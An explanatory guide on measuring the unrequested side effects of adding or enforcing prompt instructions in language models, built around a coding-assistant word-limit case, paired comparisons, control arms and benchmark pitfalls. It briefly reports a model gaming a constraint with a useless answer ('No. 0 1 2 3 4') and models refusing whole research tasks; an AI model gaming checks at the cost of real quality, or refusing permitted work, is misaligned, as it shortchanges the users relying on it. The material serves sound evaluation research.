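# How to measure the side effects of making a language model follow its prompt more strictly

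## What counts as a side effect of following a prompt more strictly

An instruction in a prompt usually changes the behavior it names, but it can also change behavior that nobody asked to change. These unrequested changes are side effects. For example, a coding assistant told to be brief may write worse code or start refusing requests it used to accept. The basic way to find side effects is to run the model on the same inputs with and without the instruction, then compare the behavior that the instruction didn't mention.

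Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dealt with a case of this in April 2026. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, uses software tools to edit a user's files and run commands. It works under a system prompt, which is text the developer places before every conversation. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to that prompt to make the assistant less wordy. The line set a limit of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for final responses, "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic reported a week later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss on the evaluations the team ran.

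Users had been complaining since early March, though not about this line. Anthropic found two other causes for their complaints: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, and a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning. While investigating, engineers also removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (ablation), this time using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with this line in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the models that run Claude Code. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

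The 3% drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks in the evaluation, any error bars, or whether the drop was relative or absolute. If the assistant had been solving 60% of the tasks (an illustrative figure), an absolute drop of 3 points would leave it at 57%, and a relative drop of 3% would leave it at 58.2%. Either could be due to chance if the test was small. Anthropic also did not disclose how many evaluations were in the broader set, and with enough evaluations, a drop of that size will appear somewhere by chance. Both models' scores fell, which is some evidence that the drop was real, but weaker evidence than two independent tests would give, since both models presumably worked through the same tasks.

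Anthropic wrote that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and later in the same post that this one addition had an outsized effect. Both can be true if the line hurt quality only alongside certain other instructions. In that case, the loss should be attributed to the combination, and the same 100-word limit might be harmless in another product's prompt.

The weeks of clean results are probably the more instructive part, because a team looked for damage, found none, and shipped. Three months later, the programmer Simon Willison asked at an event whether the team could now be sure that a change to the system prompt improved the output. Cat Wu of Anthropic answered, "We don't have complete confidence" (Willison, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). That same month, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude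 5 generation models* (2026) reported that the company had cut more than 80% of the system prompt for its newest models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". That result is reassuring only to the extent that those evaluations could have detected a small loss.

### Some working vocabulary

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then, in most settings, draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is sampling. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest choice. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

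$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next, so a difference between two runs does not by itself show that an instruction had an effect.

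A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. HumanEval, an old coding benchmark, has 164 programming problems, and a solution counts if it runs correctly. Some qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear, are hard to check automatically. Researchers often score these with a judge model, which is a second language model that scores the first one's output against a written rubric.

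The target instruction is the instruction under study, and adherence is the share of outputs that satisfy it, or a graded score of how well they do. A program can check adherence to many instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Each kind of constraint has a short Python function that checks whether the output complies. The function does not measure the output's quality, so a useless answer can get a perfect adherence score.

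### The change, its price, and the side effect

For example, a company might add one line to the system prompt of its own coding assistant: "Keep the final response to 100 words or fewer." This line deliberately omits the exception Anthropic allowed for tasks that need more detail, so that compliance can be checked by counting words, without anyone having to judge whether a long answer was justified. The limit applies to the prose of the final message, not to the code that the assistant writes into files.

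Suppose the company runs 200 programming tasks with and without the line, and checks the code against tests that the assistant cannot see. The following results are illustrative. The share of final messages with 100 words or fewer rises from 22% without the line to 91% with it, while the number of tasks on which the code passes its tests falls from 140 (70%) to 134 (67%).

The company asked for shorter messages. Some loss of detail is an unavoidable result of the limit rather than a side effect, because nobody can properly explain eight separate fixes in 100 words. The loss of six tasks, if it is real, is a side effect, because the limit doesn't cover code and a perfectly able assistant could have kept its message short and passed as many tests as before. On 200 tasks, though, that loss could easily be chance.

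A loss is a side effect if a perfectly able assistant could have avoided it while still obeying the instruction. Otherwise, it is an unavoidable result of the instruction. Suppose an assistant told to write shorter messages leaves out a one-sentence warning that a new script deletes old records. The omission is a side effect if the message restated the request instead, but unavoidable if everything in the message was more urgent than the warning. A single score for completeness combines both kinds of omission, so telling them apart requires reading some of the answers.

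When a model does what a bad instruction tells it to do, the result is the prompt author's fault and doesn't count as a side effect. For example, the older Claude Code prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default. Anthropic later conceded that this was wrong for some requests, because very complex code may need comments several lines long. A model that left out those comments was following the prompt as written.

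Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, excluded unavoidable losses from the measurement. They had each model attempt a set of tasks and kept only the ones it solved. From each correct answer they took five properties, such as its length, a keyword in it and the method it used, and added them to the original task as constraints. Then they ran the model again. Since the model had already written a correct answer that met the constraints, they cannot have made the task impossible. Yet all 21 models failed some of the tasks they had previously solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 91.4% of its former successes, averaged over mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts. GLM-Z1-32B, a smaller open model, solved only 38.2% of its former successes on code. These models date from 2025 or earlier,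 so the size of the losses may be different for current ones.

The sizes are also somewhat inflated. The set contains only successes, so rewording a prompt can turn a few borderline answers into failures but can't add new successes. Qi and colleagues reran six models on the mathematics tasks with a longer paraphrase of the question and no constraints, and the models kept between 92.6% and 97.9% of their successes. They call that drop negligible, but it is not small compared with the effect they report. Qwen2.5-7B kept 86.5% with the constraints and 92.7% with the paraphrase, so more than half of its apparent loss occurred without any constraints. Subtracting the paraphrase loss still leaves a side effect of 3 to 8 points across the six models. There was no such check for code, where the raw losses were often much larger.

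*Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?* (2026) had models list the harms a treatment can cause, with and without a requirement to give 20 to 30 items. The requirement lowered precision, the share of listed items that were correct, in every model, by between 0.09 and 0.52. Part of such a drop may be unavoidable for any model that follows the instruction, depending on how many correct items exist. If there were only 15, even a flawless model would have to add five wrong items to reach 20, so its precision could be no higher than 0.75.

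An instruction can also make a model less likely to follow the other instructions in the prompt. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), giving models a persona cut their odds of meeting any given constraint to about an eighth of what they were without one.

Side effects can also be improvements. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited models to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading comprehension, and the accuracy of four large models rose by 26 points. He attributes the rise to large models introducing errors when they are allowed to write at length. The figure comes from 115 problems that he chose because large models did worse on them than small ones, so it overstates what a word limit would do on ordinary work. Three small models lost about 3 points on the same problems. The direction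 of the effect can therefore depend on the model, and a measurement that counts only losses would miss the gains.

### Adding an instruction, or enforcing one

"Following a prompt more strictly" covers two situations. In the first, a developer adds an instruction to a prompt. In the second, the instruction is already there and the model starts to obey it more closely, for example after further training or an upgrade to a new model.

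To measure the side effects of an added instruction, one can compare the same model's answers with and without it. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, did this with current models on IFBench. They collected answers to each request with and without its constraint, and had three judge models rate how well the answers served the request. Adding the constraint lowered quality in every model they compared, with the largest drops in the models that satisfied the most constraints. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added a constraint to include exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but scored 2.00.

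To measure the effect of stricter prompt following, the prompt has to stay the same while the model changes. Yoon and colleagues also trained five small models with a reward only for satisfying constraints. Average adherence rose from 27% to 45%, while the quality rating dropped from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where a model went from failing the constraint to passing it, but it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after training. Adherence could not improve on those prompts, so the training must have damaged the answers in some more general way that newly met constraints don't explain.

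Pyatkin and colleagues saw a similar but uneven pattern a year earlier. Training of this kind raised one model's score on IFEval, an older adherence benchmark, from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its score on school mathematics fell by only about a point. Someone who had tested only mathematics would have reported that the training had almost no side effects.

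Closer obedience can also arrive without anyone asking for it. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it warned that the model "takes the instructions literally" where earlier ones read them loosely or skipped parts, and that old prompts could therefore give unexpected results. Its user guide, Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, advised people to re-read their standing instructions, because the model might now follow an old "be brief" more precisely. An upgrade changes much else besides, so comparing the old model with the new one under the same prompt cannot isolate the effect of obedience. Four runs can get closer. With illustrative pass rates for the 100-word line:

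| | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 64% | 63% | −1 point |
| Newer model | 70% | 67% | −3 points |

A company that kept the line throughout would see its pass rate rise from 63% to 67%, but would not notice that the line now lowers the rate by 3 points instead of 1. If adherence also rose between the two models, stricter obedience is a plausible but unproven reason for the extra 2-point loss. Anthropic's figures, which may be limited evidence, don't show this pattern. It reported the same 3% for Opus 4.6 as for the more literal Opus 4.7.

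The company with the 100-word line first has to decide what differs between the runs and what stays the same. It then needs tests, including some that nobody used while writing the line, and a rubric for whatever a judge model will score. The judge may react to the length of an answer, so the company has to deal with that before it trusts any quality score. After that, it can check whether the difference between 134 and 140 is more than chance, whether another wording of the limit has the same effect, and what happened to the behaviours that seemed unaffected. If the loss is still there after these checks, the company can loosen or tighten the limit and plot quality against adherence to see how much quality it loses as answers get shorter. It should trace the loss to a particular line of the prompt last, once it has good evidence that the loss is real.

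## Setting up the comparison with and without the instruction

The company runs each of its 200 programming tasks twice, once with the 100-word line in the system prompt and once without it. Each condition is an arm. Since both arms contain the same tasks, the company can compare results task by task, which makes this a paired comparison. For task $i$, let $y_i^{\text{with}}$ be 1 if the code passes its tests with the line in place and 0 if it fails, and let $y_i^{\text{without}}$ be the same score without the line. The difference on each task, and the mean difference over all $n$ tasks, are

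$$d_i = y_i^{\text{with}} - y_i^{\text{without}}, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

The mean difference estimates how much the line changes this model's pass rate on tasks like these when used in this prompt. Anthropic thought its own line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the company should test the line inside the prompt it ships.

Suppose that 126 tasks pass in both arms, 52 fail in both, 14 pass only without the line and 8 pass only with it (all illustrative). The mean difference is $(8-14)/200 = -0.03$, the 3-point loss from before. The totals, 140 passes without the line and 134 with it, would be the same if the line had broken six tasks and fixed none. That would be stronger evidence of harm, because chance tends to move results in both directions. The company should therefore keep the result of every task, not only the totals.

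Pairing also keeps differences in difficulty between tasks from affecting the comparison. If the company had tried the line on one set of 200 tasks and the old prompt on another, one set could easily have been 3 points harder. If the company runs each task several times, $y_i$ becomes the share of runs that pass, and the formulas stay the same.

### What to hold fixed

The runs with and without the target instruction should differ only in that instruction, so the model version, temperature, token limit, reasoning effort and grader all have to match. If a team compares last month's scores with this month's, the difference may also reflect anything else that changed in between. In the Claude Code case, a lower default reasoning effort was one cause of the complaints, and a team making a before-and-after comparison could have mistakenly attributed its effect to a line in the prompt.

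Reasoning effort can change adherence as well as accuracy. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), turning on a model's built-in reasoning made it better at meeting constraints that need planning across the whole answer, such as counts, but worse at meeting constraints on exact local form. These changes partly cancelled out, so the overall score didn't show much of the effect.

The token limit, which caps how much the model can write, can favour one arm even when it is the same in both. A low limit cuts off some long answers, and the 100-word line makes answers shorter, so the line would get credit for avoiding a problem that the company's test created. The company should set the limit high enough that it rarely cuts off an answer, and count the cut-off answers in each arm.

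A judge model needs the same care as the model under test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored the same material repeatedly at temperature 0, and their verdicts still flipped at rates of 2.8% and 7.9%. The company should use one version of the judge to score both arms in the same session.

With coding agents, the memory and processing power of the machine can also affect the results. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran a set of terminal tasks under six resource settings, with the same model and surrounding software. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, which is twice the loss the company is trying to measure. The engineers also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though they did not measure this. To reduce the effect of such variation on the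 comparison, the company can run both arms of each task close together in time, in random order.

The company should hold the settings fixed but let the assistant's behavior vary. If the line makes the assistant reason less or open fewer files, that may be how it damages the code. The company should record such changes, but correcting for them would remove part of the effect it wants to measure.

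The same prompt can produce different answers at temperature 0, even with identical settings. Small rounding differences can change which token is most likely, and the answers diverge from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy at temperature 0 varied with the type and number of processors and with the batch size (the number of requests the system handles together). In one example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small model's answer changed from the 58th token onwards when the same prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control the batch, so they have to measure this variation.

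### Control arms

A difference between the arms might not come from the demand for brevity. Results may vary from run to run, any extra line in that position might have the same effect, or the model may do worse with a longer input. The company can check these explanations by running more arms on the same 200 tasks.

A repeat run, meaning a second run of the prompt without the line, shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran four models on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems at temperature 0. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about evenly in both directions. Agents vary more because one early choice can change the rest of a long task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at a benchmark of real software problems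 and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, so a 3-point loss from one run per arm could be due to chance.

Suppose the company's repeat run loses 10 tasks that passed the first time and gains 9 that failed. The run with the line lost 14 and gained 8. Nearly as many tasks changed in the repeat run (19) as in the run with the line (22), so most of the individual failures with the line are poor evidence of its effect. Someone who read the 14 lost tasks looking for harm from brevity would probably find explanations for failures that were just chance.

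A placebo instruction is text that should not affect the task, with about the same length and position as the real instruction. For the 100-word limit, it might be "The user reads the final response in the main window." If the pass rate falls as much with the placebo as with the real instruction, the demand for brevity is not the cause. The loss would still matter to the company's users, but a higher word limit wouldn't fix it.

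Writing an inert placebo is hard. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a request for a clear choice with a brief explanation as its placebo. That suited a study of false correlations, but requesting a brief explanation would ruin a test of a word limit. Adherence is a partial check, because a placebo that raises the share of messages under 100 words also encourages brevity.

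When an instruction has a lot of content, the placebo can keep the instruction's form and change what it says. In *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models repairing their own code, the placebo kept the layout of the error feedback but either removed the relevant details or replaced them with errors from a different task. This tests whether the content of the feedback matters or whether any text with the same layout would work as well.

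An extra arm can also separate the effects of things that changed together. In the main comparison of *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), the arm with feedback had failing code, an added instruction and a longer prompt. The researchers therefore ran another arm with only the instruction added, which raised the average prompt length from 406 characters to 478, compared with 1,290 for the full version. The instruction alone had no detectable effect, though they noted that they could have missed a small one. Because the arm did not separate the code from the extra length, they did not claim that the code itself caused the rest of the difference.

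A long target instruction needs a separate control for length. A nine-word line barely lengthens a prompt, but a page of style rules might lengthen it enough to affect results. The company can pad the task prompt without adding content and see whether results get worse, but the type of padding matters. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reported that performance fell even when the padding was only blank space. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) found that blank space is a poor stand-in for length. On a general-knowledge test, a small model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

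Liu also had models look up a fact buried in a long text. Neutral padding barely hurt their performance, but statements that gave a competing answer to the same question hurt it badly. Padding should therefore be ordinary readable text that doesn't resemble the material the model has to use. Liu's models were small and the lookup task was artificial, but *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found that success rates stayed broadly similar when irrelevant text more than doubled the length of the input.

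The five arms might give the following illustrative results.

| Arm | Messages of 100 words or fewer | Tasks passed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 22% | 140 |
| Repeat run without the line | 21% | 139 |
| Placebo instruction | 23% | 138 |
| Lengthened task prompt | 22% | 140 |
| With the line | 91% | 134 |

Here the placebo did not change adherence, and every control arm lost fewer tasks than the real line. That makes brevity a more likely cause, but the real line lost only four more tasks than the placebo, and a significance test is needed to judge whether a gap that small could be due to chance.

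### When leaving the line out removes information

The arm without the instruction is a fair baseline only if the instruction contained nothing the model needed for the task. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large an effect leaving out needed information can have. The benchmark asks an agent to improve a customer's working system. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 matches a solution written by experts. One prompt stated the problem, the rules and constraints for the solution, and how the result would be scored. Another stated only the problem, and the agent had to find out the rest from documents and simulated staff.

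On the same 20 tasks, with three runs of each, removing the constraints lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 0.82 to 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.74 to 0.45, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.73 to 0.39. The average drop was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.39. The constraints contained facts on which the score depended, so someone who treated them as the target instruction would wrongly attribute a 0.28 improvement to following instructions.

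The drop also partly reflects the benchmark's penalty for taking up staff time, not just lower quality in the finished systems. Without the constraints, that penalty rose from between 0.07 and 0.10 to between 0.18 and 0.24. The fuller prompt also revealed the scoring method, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints.

Deleting the 100-word line removes no information about the code. Deleting a line such as "Use only Python 3.8 features, because the server runs Python 3.8" would remove a fact along with the demand. To measure the effect of the demand, the company should keep the fact ("The server runs Python 3.8") in both arms and add or remove only the demand.

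### SustainScore and its missing control

The experiment by Qi and colleagues, which turned features of a model's correct answers into constraints, is a with-and-without comparison with an unusual baseline. They call its measure SustainScore. For a model $M$,

$$\text{SustainScore}_M = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}},\; C \sim \text{Gen}(M(x))}\left[\,J_x\big(M(x \oplus C)\big)\right]$$

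Here $\mathcal{X}_{\text{succ}}$ is the set of tasks the model solved without constraints, $C$ is a set of constraints generated from its correct answer $M(x)$, and $x \oplus C$ is the task with those constraints added. $J_x$ is 1 if the new answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of previously solved tasks that the model still solves.

The mathematics tasks were 1,000 problems drawn equally from GSM8K, SVAMP, OlympiadBench and MATH500, which range from school exercises to competition problems. Another 1,200 questions, from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHop and Musique, required combining several facts. The code tasks were the 164 HumanEval problems and 150 from MCEval in C, C++ and Python. Scripts extracted a length and a keyword constraint from each correct answer, and a language model wrote constraints describing the answer's method, style and structure. The researchers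 checked 200 constraints by hand and found that 195 matched the original answer.

GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but kept only 50.8% of its successes on code. A model can be good at satisfying constraints and still become much worse at solving the task when it has to satisfy them.

Some failures are errors of reasoning. In one arithmetic problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write at least 18 sentences under clear headings. It correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but added them up to 86 instead of 122. In another failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to include the word "close" in a function or variable name, so it renamed the function the task had specified. The answer counted as a failure even though its logic was correct. Both are side effects, but only the first suggests that the constraint disrupted the model's reasoning.

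Rerunning only the tasks the assistant solved the first time can make its performance appear to drop even if the prompt hasn't changed. Suppose the company's assistant always solves 120 of its 200 tasks, solves 40 half the time and never solves the other 40. On the first run it will solve about 140 tasks, including 20 of the borderline ones. On a second run it will fail about 10 of those 20, so a test that reruns only the 140 successes would show about 130 solved, a 7% loss. A test that reruns all 200 tasks would still show about 140 solved, because the assistant will also solve about 10 of the borderline tasks it failed before.

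In general, if $p$ is the probability that the model solves a given task, the expected share of successes that repeat is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

This equals 1 only if the model solves every task either always or never. Faghih and colleagues derive the same expression for the probability of repeating a success under a new wording, and their data show how many gains a test limited to earlier successes would miss. The median model failed at least one paraphrase of 18% of the school mathematics problems it had solved in their original wording, and solved at least one paraphrase of 64% of those it had failed.

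Qi and colleagues reran six models with a longer paraphrase, which partly substitutes for the plain repeat run they did not include. Dividing the loss under the paraphrase by the loss under the constraints gives the share of the apparent effect that occurs without any constraints.

| Model | Kept with longer paraphrase | Kept with constraints | Share of loss present without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
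| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 70% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 52% |

Across the six models, the share is 51%. About half of the measured loss on mathematics would therefore have appeared without the constraints, which account for roughly 5 points on average. The paraphrase changes both the wording and the length of the question, and either could cause some failures, so its loss cannot be attributed to chance alone. Rerunning the unchanged question would have shown how much was due to chance.

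On code, selection cannot explain the whole loss. GPT-4.1-mini first solved 77.1% of the code tasks and then kept 50.8% of those, so it lost about 38% of all the tasks. If only chance were at work, a full rerun would gain about as many tasks as it lost. But the model could have gained at most the 22.9% of tasks it had failed the first time, so at least 15 points of the loss must have another cause. The constraints are the obvious candidate, but the changed wording may also have contributed, since there was no paraphrase arm for code.

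The design would be fairer if, after the first run has supplied the constraints, the researchers ran every selected task twice more, once with the constraints and once without, and compared only these new runs. Borderline tasks would then have the same chance to fail in both arms, and a task that failed without the constraints but passed with them would count as a gain. For tasks the model failed the first time, the constraints could come from another model's correct answer.

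*SciMIF* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and a large Qwen3.5 model on scientific questions with and without added requirements, and did not select on success. Accuracy was generally higher without the requirements in most fields. This is useful evidence from newer models, but some of the loss may be unavoidable if a requirement ruled out a good answer. SustainScore was designed to prevent that problem.

Trying several versions of an instruction and reporting the best one creates the same statistical problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions repeatedly and keep any version that scored better on a small set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final version's score on the set was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on other tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was still 1 to 5 points. If the company tries ten wordings of its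 word limit and picks the one with the smallest loss, it needs to measure that loss again on new tasks.

### More constraints, and where the model attends

Qi and colleagues also varied the number of constraints, asking eight models to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their answers to mathematics problems. The models satisfied more than 94% of the keyword constraints on average but solved only about 84% of the problems they had solved without them. Most of the loss came within the first five keywords, and adding more had little further effect.

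Selecting only tasks the model had already passed would produce part of that shape by itself. Without a rerun, the score with no keywords is 100% by construction. The first change to the prompt gives every borderline task a new chance to fail, and further changes add little to that loss. Rerunning the tasks without keywords would give the curve a proper starting point, perhaps several points below 100%. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence that the first few constraints cause most of the harm.

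Qi and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the models by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. At each step of an answer, they found the smallest group of tokens that together received half of the attention and calculated what fraction of that group belonged to the constraints. They divided this fraction by the constraints' share of all the text so far, so a score above 1 means that constraint tokens were over-represented in the group. Across seven models on mathematics tasks, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer.

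Qi and colleagues suggest that excessive attention to the constraints interferes with reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. A model that has already gone wrong may attend more to the constraints because it has little else to work with, and harder problems may cause both more failures and more attention to the constraints. The score also tends by construction to rise with length. As an answer grows, the constraints become a smaller share of the text, so the same fraction of attended tokens gives a higher score. If failed answers were longer, that could produce some of the gap. Liu found that attention to the relevant fact predicted lookup errors far better than length did, but called the result predictive rather than causal because the experiment never changed the attention directly. A stronger test of Qi and colleagues' explanation would reduce attention to the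 constraints during answers that usually fail and check whether more of them came out right.

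## Choosing tests of capability and over-refusal

A paired comparison can detect a loss only on the tasks it includes. Anthropic's first evaluations of its word limit missed the drop, and the company has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A broad suite helps only if it includes tasks on which the instruction could plausibly hurt performance, the scores have room to fall, and the grading distinguishes between kinds of failure.

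The company should also hold out some of the tests, meaning that nobody uses them while writing the instruction. It can split its tasks at the start, use one half while drafting, and run the other half once the wording is final.

### Three groups of inputs

The company should sort its tasks by how the instruction ought to affect them. The 100-word line is meant for routine changes after which the assistant writes a long summary that nobody needs. It should make no difference to tasks where the final message was already short. It conflicts with tasks where the user also asks for a detailed written explanation. Sorted this way, the 200 tasks might give these illustrative results:

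| Group | Tasks | Passed without the line | Passed with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long summaries nobody needs | 100 | 76 | 76 |
| Messages already short | 70 | 52 | 51 |
| User asks for a detailed explanation | 30 | 12 | 7 |

The totals are still 140 and 134, but five of the six lost tasks are in the smallest group, where the pass rate falls from 40% to 23%. The overall loss of 3 points depends on how many tasks of each kind the company included. If half of its users' requests were for detailed explanations, the same results would imply a loss of about 9 points. Losing five tasks out of 30 could still be chance, so the company should write more tasks of that kind before it acts on the result.

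A loss also calls for a different response in each group. If the model gets worse at tasks with short messages, where the line had nothing to change, the company should look for a different wording. Where the line conflicts with the request, the company has to decide before the test which the model should follow.

Averaging tests that measure different things can hide a result in the same way. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked on existing safety tests and on newly generated harmful requests. The average of nine existing tests gave a ranking almost unrelated to the new one, with a rank correlation of −0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two of the nine tests measured whether outputs contained harmful language rather than whether models refused harmful requests. Without those two, the correlation was 0.670.

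### What each kind of task can reveal

The same constraints can have little effect on one kind of task and badly damage performance on another. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini kept 94.3% of its earlier successes on mathematics and 83.6% on questions that combine several facts, but only 50.8% on code. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept about 92% on both mathematics and code, but only 62.4% on the multi-fact questions. Rerunning only tasks that a model had already solved inflates these losses, but is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. Because the most affected task differs between models, a team can't pick one in advance and test only that.

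Mathematics problems are most useful for testing instructions that restrict how a model shows its working, such as "give only the answer". Rules about tone or layout will often not change the score, because the answers are short and easy to check. If the model reasons privately before it answers, a limit on the final message may not affect its mathematics score at all, and an unchanged score is then little evidence that other work is unaffected.

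Rules about naming, format and length can easily break code, because changing a single name can make a program fail. The tests should call the code exactly as the user's other software would. Otherwise they will miss cases where the assistant's logic is correct but the other software can't use the code.

Multi-step agent tasks can expose the effects of instructions about when to ask permission, how much to write between actions, and what is out of scope. Small effects accumulate over the steps. If an instruction makes an assistant wrongly refuse 1% of steps, and the refusals are independent, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of at least one refusal ($1-0.99^{20}$). In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out that one refusal can end an automated research task, and they cite a protein-design test in which three of six models refused every task. Current models' scores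 on agent benchmarks also still have room to rise or fall. On FDE-Gym, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.82 with the fuller prompt.

Factual questions are a good test of instructions that ask for caution, such as "do not guess". The score needs to count right, wrong and declined answers separately, because a model that declines more often will give fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) let the model decline questions in a first pass, then made it answer those questions in a second. Suppose a caution line makes an assistant decline 20 more questions out of 200, and a second pass shows that it would have answered 12 of them correctly. The line has prevented 8 wrong answers and lost 12 right ones, and the company can judge whether that is worthwhile.

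Instructions about tone, persona and length are likely to damage open-ended writing in ways that no program can check. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a system prompt meant to reduce needless refusals. On ordinary open-ended requests, the prompt lowered a judge model's score for depth from 3.88 to 3.17 and raised its score for clarity from 4.85 to 4.96. A single quality score would not have shown these changes separately.

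A test suite can include many metrics. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 15, but each added test increases the chance that at least one score drops by luck.

### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that real differences between them hardly show. Deniz and colleagues found an example in Google's Gemma 3 family. On newly generated harmful requests, the safety score fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest, a gap of 8.3 points. On existing tests, the gap was only 1.1 points. The 8.3-point gap doesn't measure the loss on ordinary requests, because Deniz and colleagues deliberately chose items on which models disagree, which tends to widen gaps.

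A standard model from the theory of testing shows why easy items are insensitive. Let $\theta$ be the model's ability and $b$ the difficulty of an item. The probability of passing, and the effect on it of a small change in ability, are

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p)$$

The second expression is largest when $p$ is one half. If an instruction lowers $\theta$ by 0.2, the pass rate drops by about 5 points on items the model passes half the time, 2 points on items it passes 90% of the time, and 0.2 points on items it passes 99% of the time. Items the model almost never passes are just as uninformative, because their pass rate is already close to zero.

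Deniz and colleagues use the same quantity, $p(1-p)$, to choose items that separate models, where $p$ is the share of models that pass. To study one instruction, the company should instead calculate $p$ from repeated runs of its own assistant without that instruction. It can favour tasks that the assistant passes, say, 20% to 80% of the time, and keep a few easy ones because failing those would be alarming. It then has to run the chosen tasks again with and without the instruction, because the runs used to select them would make a biased baseline.

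A test's ceiling can also be well below 100%. In the code test of Qi and colleagues, five of the six strongest models had the same accuracy without constraints, 77.1%. A likelier explanation than coincidence is that the remaining tasks were broken or graded too strictly. A saturated test conceals small losses, but this one still showed large ones, since the five models kept between 50.8% and 92.6% of their successes under constraints.

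### Answers the parser cannot read

Many tests use a parser, a small program that finds the answer in the model's output. If an instruction changes the format of the output, the parser may fail on answers that are correct. Suppose the company runs 200 mathematics questions and the parser looks for the words "Final answer", which the assistant sometimes drops to save space (illustrative figures):

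| | Right | Wrong | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 170 | 26 | 4 |
| With the line | 164 | 18 | 18 |

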